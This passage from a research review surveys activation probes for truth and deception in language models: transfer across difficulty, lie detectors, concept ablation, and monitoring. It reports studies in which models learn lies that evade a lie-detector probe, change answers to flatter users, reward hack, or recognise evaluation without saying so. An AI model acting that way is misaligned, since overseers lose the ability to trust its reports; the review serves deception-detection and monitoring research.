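Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. An ensemble combines 128 or 256 directions, which are either random or the top principal components. One version adds the directions one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the current ensemble on most examples. Another gives each direction a weight based on its AUROC on the easy questions:

weight ∝ e^((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

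A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

Their other remedy is to train a single probe by minimizing the sum of the CCS loss on unlabelled hard questions and a supervised loss on labelled easy ones. They hope the hard questions will show which features matter in the real task and the easy labels will rule out features unrelated to truth.

When the prompt asked for accuracy, only ensembles of principal components matched factual accuracy better than political leaning. Otherwise the gains were inconsistent. With few or no malicious commands in the training data, neither remedy exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, so on the 70B model both did worse than the plain easy-to-hard probe. Adding unlabelled data from the real task can evidently make a good direction worse.

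The researchers used true labels to choose the better end of each unlabelled direction, which a real team could not do on its hard questions. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so their results do not show that either would have done better.

### Harder versions of the same question

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* tests probes on gradually harder tasks, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the main model, a probe trained on statements about which country a city is in also worked on negated statements and on pairs of statements joined by "and", but only if it read a middle or late layer. When it read layers 4 to 10, it got almost every negated statement wrong, even though it was nearly perfect on ordinary ones. So good results on easy questions don't by themselves show that a probe has learned to detect truth.

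The probes largely failed when the model had to count, for example to judge whether exactly two of five cities are in Germany. Training a probe on two-city lists didn't help much. Its AUROC on five-city lists was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. The activations did contain information about the right answer, but the direction learned from the easier task missed most of it.

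Failures in arithmetic may have a different cause. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three, and the activations for true and false statements also became harder to separate. The model may not have worked out the answer while reading, and a better direction can't recover an answer the model has not computed. A model that writes out its reasoning first might do better, but the paper did not test reasoning models.

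Asking the model whether a statement is correct can improve transfer. With this instruction in the prompt, probes trained on two-operation sums averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the simple statements about cities, which they had classified poorly without it. But the instruction also changed the direction, so a team should use the same prompt format for its easy and hard questions.

Fine-tuning has had mixed results with harder questions too. Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy examples often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard examples. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of models, using a formula from educational testing:

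chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model with an ability of 1 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73 per cent of the time, and one of difficulty 3 correctly 12 per cent of the time. The researchers divided each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the others. The models improved most on groups similar in difficulty to the one they were trained on. When the gap in difficulty was wide, fine-tuning sometimes made them worse.

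The training method may explain part of the disagreement. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used, was the only method that did not improve performance on the larger problems. A form of reinforcement learning did best.

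Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions that are hard for models are often not the ones people consider hard. School grade and expert ratings, for instance, had little or no correlation with their estimates of difficulty for models. Oversight is concerned with questions that are hard for people, and some of those may be easy for a capable model. Most reviewers missed the unchecked quantity, for example, but such a model may detect it easily. Transfer to questions that are hard only for people could therefore be better than these experiments suggest, though transfer to questions that are also hard for the model could be as bad or worse.

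### New topics and new kinds of truth

Directions can also fail on a new topic of similar difficulty. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth directions from different tasks are often almost at right angles to each other. Probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but not to specialized fields. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found better transfer between logical variations of a statement, but weaker results on trivia and exam questions. It suggests that success depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

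Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to reconcile such findings by proposing that a model has many truth directions, some of which work across most topics and others only within one. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) worked well on the other four.

The same probes were barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, at detecting when the model had changed its answer to please a user. In these cases, a user who claimed expertise stated a belief, and the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree. This failure is worrying because a truth direction should help to expose agreement with a confident but mistaken person. Training the model for chat may contribute to the failure, since a probe trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on this test in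 the base version of the model but 0.62 in the chat version.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including this one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist and that training on narrow data fails to find them. But they tested the probe on the same kinds of examples they trained it on, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie. They warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss one.

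They also found that they could predict transfer between two datasets from the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. This correlation explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary angle between the probes' directions. Right angles can be misleading because activations hardly vary along most of the thousands of dimensions. Calculating the correlation requires a probe trained on labels for the new dataset, which a team would not have for questions that nobody can answer.

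Probes for other concepts may transfer more easily than probes for truth. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm, using only synthetic examples from GPT-4o. On six outside datasets, including medical records and real chatbot conversations, the probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text. Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved them significantly. The best probe still caught only 43 per cent of high-stakes cases when limited to one false alarm per 100 low-stakes cases. The researchers had also removed ambiguous cases, so the study tested transfer to new settings more than transfer to questions that people struggle to judge.

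### When the model's answer and the truth come apart

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates the ambiguity in Alice's labels with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but reverse for a rival. The secret number and the required answer are always the same with allies, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either. If it tracks the required answer, it will rank the truth exactly backwards in conversations with rivals.

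Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it always lied to rivals. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1. The model therefore still represented the truth, though the first result alone might suggest it had stopped. At earlier layers, even probes trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 1, which fits the advice of Mallen and colleagues to avoid late layers.

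The game is very simple, and the prompt states the secret, so the probes may only have detected a copy of it. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples. But any team that trains a probe on easy questions faces the same ambiguity. Developers can correct a model's mistakes on these questions, so the model will usually answer them truthfully. To separate truth from the model's answer, the team needs some examples that people know the model answers wrongly.

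Telling a model to lie is one way to get such examples, and probes trained on prompted lies often transfer well. Jayabahu cites earlier probes that reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new strategic deception scenarios. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe works across model families, languages and ways of eliciting the lie. The transfer between languages persisted when the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length as the lying ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can also transfer from a base model to a distilled one.

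Lies that a model learns in training seem harder to detect than lies it tells because a prompt asks for them. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, point out that many models trained to say false things may not believe those things are false, which makes earlier tests difficult to interpret. They trained 13 reasoning models whose written reasoning shows that they believe the opposite of what they say. In their tests, detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities became much less accurate when the lying came from training. If bad labels teach a model to give false answers, its errors will resemble these trained lies more than the prompted ones.

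Restricting a probe to some of the directions in a model's representations may help it transfer to new settings. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) had a language model read the examples at each end of every principal component and judge whether the contrast looked like deception in general. They then trained probes on only the highest-scoring components. This method closed 78 per cent of the gap to the best achievable transfer on reports of insider trading, but only 25 per cent on deliberate underperformance. It requires no labels from the new setting, but the language model has to recognize deception from examples.

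Fine-tuned detectors have the same difficulty with new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether the models themselves had lied in a conversation. Average AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help. The detectors seemed to learn surface features, since training on denials of one ability transferred to denials of another but not to factual lies.

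Larger models that were only prompted often did better than the fine-tuned detectors, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99. But GPT-5 assigned the final labels after being given the true answers, and it changed about a quarter of the original labels. The test therefore covers lies that GPT-5 can recognize when given the true answers, which a supervisor would not have for questions that nobody can answer.

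## Using directions to save or repair supervision

A direction that a team can't trust on its own may still be useful alongside labels. The team could use it to extend a few good labels to many more examples, or to keep a model from learning an unwanted pattern in flawed data. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on what good labels cost and how many the team would need for fine-tuning.

### Dividing a labelling budget

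Mallen and Belrose looked for the best way to divide a budget between good labels at $1 each and weak labels at 10 cents. These prices are hypothetical, and a good label for a difficult question could cost far more. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on weak labels from a small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, and then on a separate set of good labels. In some runs, they also put two examples with weak labels in each prompt to make the task clearer. The table shows the best results, averaged over three datasets.

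| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes. With a small budget, a team can't buy enough labels of either kind for accuracy to level off, so it does best to buy as many weak labels as possible. With a large budget, it can buy enough good labels to do without weak ones. In between, weak labels help until accuracy starts to level off, after which additional money is better spent on good labels.

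The shares in the table are percentages of labels, not of dollars. A team that spent $257 with a 90 per cent share of weak labels would have about 1,220 weak labels and 135 good ones, splitting its money roughly equally between them. At $1,025, only about $42 would go to weak labels. The boundaries between regimes depend on the task. On average across a different set of five datasets, using only good labels was already best at about $1,024.

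This comparison did not test a probe, but its results show how accurate one would have to be. With $65, a team could train a probe on 65 good labels, and it would need to beat 75 per cent accuracy to be the better choice. With $257, it would need to beat 77 per cent using at most 257 good labels.

A probe could also replace the weak supervisor. If a probe trained on the 135 good labels could label new examples as accurately as Qwen does, the team would save about $120 and could buy nearly twice as many good labels. With a budget of $1,025, the same change would save only 4 per cent.

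More capable models need fewer labels, so using directions can save fewer of them. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, 256 good labels were enough to bring out most of Llama 3 70B's ability, but 1,024 did not reliably do the same for the 8B model. GPT-4o mini reached 92 per cent accuracy with ten examples. But MMLU resembles the text that models train on, so an unfamiliar task might need many more labels.

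### Turning good labels into a cheap reward

Probes could save more when every label requires research. A long answer may contain dozens of factual claims, and reinforcement learning needs a score for each of the many answers a model writes during training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to supply these scores. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their aim was to reduce hallucinations, or false claims, in long answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B. The method has four steps:

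1. Gemma answers questions on subjects such as biology and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picks out the factual claims and checks them using web search.
2. The researchers train two probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's labels. One probe locates claims, and the other estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. When that probability is high, Gemma chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a passage that does so. Gemini grades a sample of these passages, and the researchers train one probe to predict the grades of retractions and another to predict those of corrections.
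4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring passages more likely. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the passage is legible and on topic.

These probes are more complex than a single direction because they use attention to combine activations from several tokens. They are still small and take little compute to run compared with a language model.

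The finished system wrote 32 versions of each passage and used the probes to choose among them. It hallucinated 58 per cent less than the original Gemma. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from the retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from including these in the answer, which made the model hallucinate less in the text that followed.

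Of the 58 points, 48 depend on running the probes while the model writes. Reinforcement learning didn't produce all of these points. Before that training, Gemma already hallucinated about 31 per cent less with the same monitoring and its own corrections placed in the text. The monitoring caught only 56 per cent of false claims, and Gemma mishandled 42 per cent of those.

Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or about 90 times as much. A team would also need to pay for the labels used to train the probes, but it could reuse the probes for every later reward.

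The method provides little evidence about doing without good supervision, because the probes learned to predict verdicts from Gemini, which could look up facts that Gemma may not have known. The probes extended good labels to many more examples but didn't remove the need for them. If Gemini consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could learn the same mistake, and the evaluation might miss it because Gemini also graded the final results. The researchers audited labels by hand to reduce this risk.

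Choosing passages with probes on Gemma's activations, rather than with Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10, raised the success rate by nearly 15 percentage points. In both cases, the researchers chose one of 256 passages that the untrained model had written for each false claim. But the probes had learned from Gemini's grades, so part of their advantage may come from those labels.

### Removing a concept while the model trains

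A team may have no better labels to spread. If it knows what is wrong with its data, it can try to stop the model from learning that particular pattern. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a way to do this by removing a direction during training. If v is a direction of length 1, the method replaces each activation h with:

h − (h · v) v

This sets the component along v to zero. It also prevents gradient descent from adjusting the model through that component, so the model has to fit the data in some other way. After training, the model runs with that component intact.

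The persuasiveness example shows why removing a direction could help with bad labels. When annotators followed persuasiveness on a random 60 per cent of statements, every method was right only half the time. Removing the persuasiveness direction, (0, 1), turns each activation from (t, 3s) into (t, 0), which leaves only the truth coordinate. The labels still match the truth on 70 per cent of statements, so the best remaining rule is to follow truth, which classifies every statement correctly.

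This repair works only because we know that persuasiveness caused the errors and which direction represents it. In real models, the researchers had to find the directions. They fine-tuned a model on the flawed data and computed the principal components of the changes in its activations. They then read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, judged which components represented unwanted concepts, and fine-tuned the original model again with those components removed. They also tried features from sparse autoencoders, which they interpreted in a similar way.

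The main test trained models on insecure code, which can make them misbehave on unrelated questions. Some of the directions found were active on text about violence, illegal activities or secrets. Removing principal components reduced misbehaviour 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral Small 24B, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples reduced misbehaviour less in models that wrote the same amount of insecure code. Human judgment also helped, since the components people chose worked better than random ones or those with the most variation.

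Other tests used data in which a misleading cue always agreed with the right answer. In one task, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, but it could also succeed by matching gender stereotypes about professions. After ordinary fine-tuning, models usually failed when the researchers reversed the cue. Removing directions related to the cue raised accuracy from near 0 to near 100 per cent in some cases. This method failed in a task that involved distinguishing questions about subject-verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because the researchers couldn't isolate features for two such similar concepts.

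The labels in these tasks were correct but fit two rules, which is also the problem with a human simulator. A team could try to remove the direction for what people would say, but this could also remove much of the information about truth, as with normalizing within clusters. The model might also reconstruct the unwanted concept from other directions or learn a different rule that nobody anticipated.

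The method takes a lot of manual work because automated interpretation still does worse than people. If a team can write examples of the behaviour it wants, the researchers expect training on them to work better against this kind of misbehaviour.

### Adding the concept instead

Research on persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as malice, takes almost the opposite approach to concept ablation. A discussion below the post on concept ablation compares the two methods. Researchers add the unwanted direction while the model trains and stop adding it afterwards. Suppose training on the flawed data would push the model 3 units along a direction for malice. If the researchers add those 3 units themselves, the model can fit the data without learning to produce them. The malice should then disappear when the researchers stop adding the direction.

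Removing a direction from a model's activations can have the same effect as adding it. If the activations normally have a component of −2 along the direction for malice, setting that component to zero is the same as adding 2. The concept ablation paper therefore tested changing only the activations and changing only the gradients. In one of its two models, changing only the activations worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, changing only the activations had no effect, but changing only the gradients recovered most of the benefit.

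They also tried adding a fixed vector during training, calculated from the average component that the method removes. Adding the vector worked in one model and subtracting it worked in the other, and in both cases they had to make it three to five times longer. A team using this approach therefore has to find the right sign and strength as well as choose the trait. Choosing the trait may be easier than in concept ablation, which requires finding the directions that fine-tuning would change. For steering, any vector that produces a similar kind of misbehaviour might work.

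### A lie detector in the labelling process

Researchers can also use a direction to correct labels before training on them. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with 65,000 examples of a user asking a chatbot about facts in its prompt. Each example had a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app, and the deceptive reply conceals that the app had recommended unsuitable content to children.

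The researchers assumed that cheap annotators are fooled by lies and tend to prefer them, while costly ones recognize them. They used correct labels for 5 per cent of the examples to train a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. The probe then checked the remaining examples and sent suspected lies to the costly annotators. A formula stood in for all of the annotators. It gave a truthful reply a value of 1, a lie that the probe missed a value of 2, and a lie that it caught a value of −1. The chance of preferring a missed lie to the truth was:

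e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73

Cundy and Gleave trained models on the resulting preferences in two ways. DPO used the fixed pairs of replies. With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model generated several replies to each question, a reward model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The table shows how often three of the trained models lied. The true-positive rate is the share of lies that the probe caught during labelling.

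| Training method | True-positive rate | Replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the models' rate of lying jumped to more than 85 per cent once the true-positive rate fell below about 70 to 75 per cent, and the probe used in training rarely caught the lies. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25 per cent at realistic true-positive rates. GPT-4o identified the lies and agreed with people in 91 per cent of cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the methods is far too large for judging errors to explain.

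It may seem strange that a probe which catches 70 per cent of lies could fail so badly. If it catches a share τ of them, the average value of a lie is:

2(1 − τ) − τ = 2 − 3τ

The truth has a value of 1, and lying at random has a higher average value only if τ is below one third. But the GRPO models tried many replies, and training reinforced the kinds of lie that the probe missed, so their lies weren't random. A DPO model is trained on only two ready-made replies to each question, so it has much less opportunity to learn which lies escape detection.

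GRPO also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. When the probe caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of replies. With the weakest penalty, every reply followed a template beginning "Responding with caution". When the probe caught about 90 per cent of lies, the strength of the penalty made much less difference.

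Lowering the probe's threshold raises the true-positive rate but also produces more false alarms. In these experiments, a threshold that flagged 1 truthful reply in 1,000 caught about 68 per cent of lies, and one that flagged 1 in 100 caught about 91 per cent. The extra reviews would probably be worthwhile, since models trained with GRPO were mostly deceptive at the lower true-positive rate and mostly honest at the higher one. But more capable systems may need a higher rate to stay honest. A more powerful reward model generally led to more lying at the same true-positive rate, presumably because it was better at predicting which lies the annotators would reward.

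### What happens to a direction under training pressure

A probe that detects lies well may become less informative once a model is trained to score well on it. If the probe uses the activations of the model in training, gradient descent can change how the model represents a lie, so that lies no longer stand out along the probe's direction. Cundy and Gleave, and Prasad and colleagues, avoided this by running their probes on a frozen copy of the original model. But the model in training could still change what it wrote, and the lie detector partly depended on wording.

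Even without deception, selecting for a high score also selects for the probe's mistakes. Suppose the score is a reply's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If the team picks the highest-scoring of many replies, that reply can be expected to be better than average by only half as much as its score suggests, with error accounting for the rest. The problem is worse if a model learns to use a phrase that reliably raises the score, because its score can then improve without its replies getting any better.

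Feature rewards worked better than this might suggest. Using the probes to choose among more passages kept improving the results, up to 256. The trained Gemma also made almost as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't reduced hallucinations by saying less.

The two studies gave the models different incentives. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the model got more reward for an undetected lie than for the truth. With feature rewards, a false correction gets no more reward than a true one with the same probe score, and learning to write true ones may have been easier. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training could change this. Human raters who prefer confident falsehoods would create an incentive closer to the one in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

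A direction can remain partly informative after a model has learned to evade it. When the probe caught only 57 per cent of lies during labelling, the trained model's lies mostly scored just below the threshold, and many scored far higher than truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also raised more false alarms. A team that kept the old threshold and counted alarms would have concluded that the model was almost always honest.

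Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend using separate monitors to check whether a model has adapted to the monitor used in labelling. They also advise a true-positive rate above 90 per cent, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model, and training methods that explore less, such as DPO. Their experiment used simulated annotators and lies that directly contradicted the prompt, so these thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

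### A second opinion on labels

Outside training, a direction can help a supervisor find mistakes in existing labels. The supervisor can recheck the examples on which the probe and the annotators disagree. This misses any mistakes the probe shares with the annotators, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show how many there are.

Suppose annotators give yes-or-no labels to 1,000 snippets and get 100 wrong, while a probe gets 200 wrong. The next table compares two such probes, one whose errors are unrelated to the annotators' and one that repeats 90 of their 100 mistakes.

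| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' mistakes that the probe gets right | 80 | 10 |
| Correct labels that the probe gets wrong | 180 | 110 |
| Snippets to recheck | 260 | 120 |
| Share of rechecked labels that are wrong | 31% | 8% |

Both probes are 80 per cent accurate. If a probe's errors are unrelated to the label errors, rechecking the labels it disagrees with, about a quarter of the total, finds four fifths of the mistakes. If its errors are mostly shared with the labels, the team would do better to recheck labels at random, since 10 per cent of those would be wrong.

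A probe trained on the annotators' labels is likely to share their systematic errors. A probe trained on a small, carefully checked set, or on easy questions if it transfers to harder ones, is a better candidate for checking those labels. For code review, the team could build the small set from flaws that someone has confirmed by running the program. It could then recheck the labels the probe flags and a random sample of labels, to measure whether the probe finds more mistakes than chance.

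Another option is to buy good labels for the examples a model is least sure about. Mallen and Belrose did this after fine-tuning a model on weak labels. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent, but there was no gain at $65, $1,025 or $4,097. The method won't select mistakes that the model has learned from the weak labels and is confident about. Disagreement with a separate probe could reveal such mistakes.

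### Monitoring a model in use

A probe can also monitor a model after training. It reuses activations the model has already computed, so running it on every reply takes little extra compute. However, serious misbehaviour should be rare, so most alarms may be false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive, and a probe catches 91 per cent of these while flagging 1 per cent of honest replies. It will raise 91 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms will be correct. That is too few to act on automatically, but checking the 1,090 flagged replies takes far less work than checking all 100,000.

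OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered internal system, with activation probes at the bottom, followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them and, eventually, people. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and describes probes that detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be useful.

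In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Monitoring activations is becoming more important because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. One response is to translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During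 an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

The UK's AI Security Institute notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring that many such techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying techniques that inspect activations is becoming more urgent.
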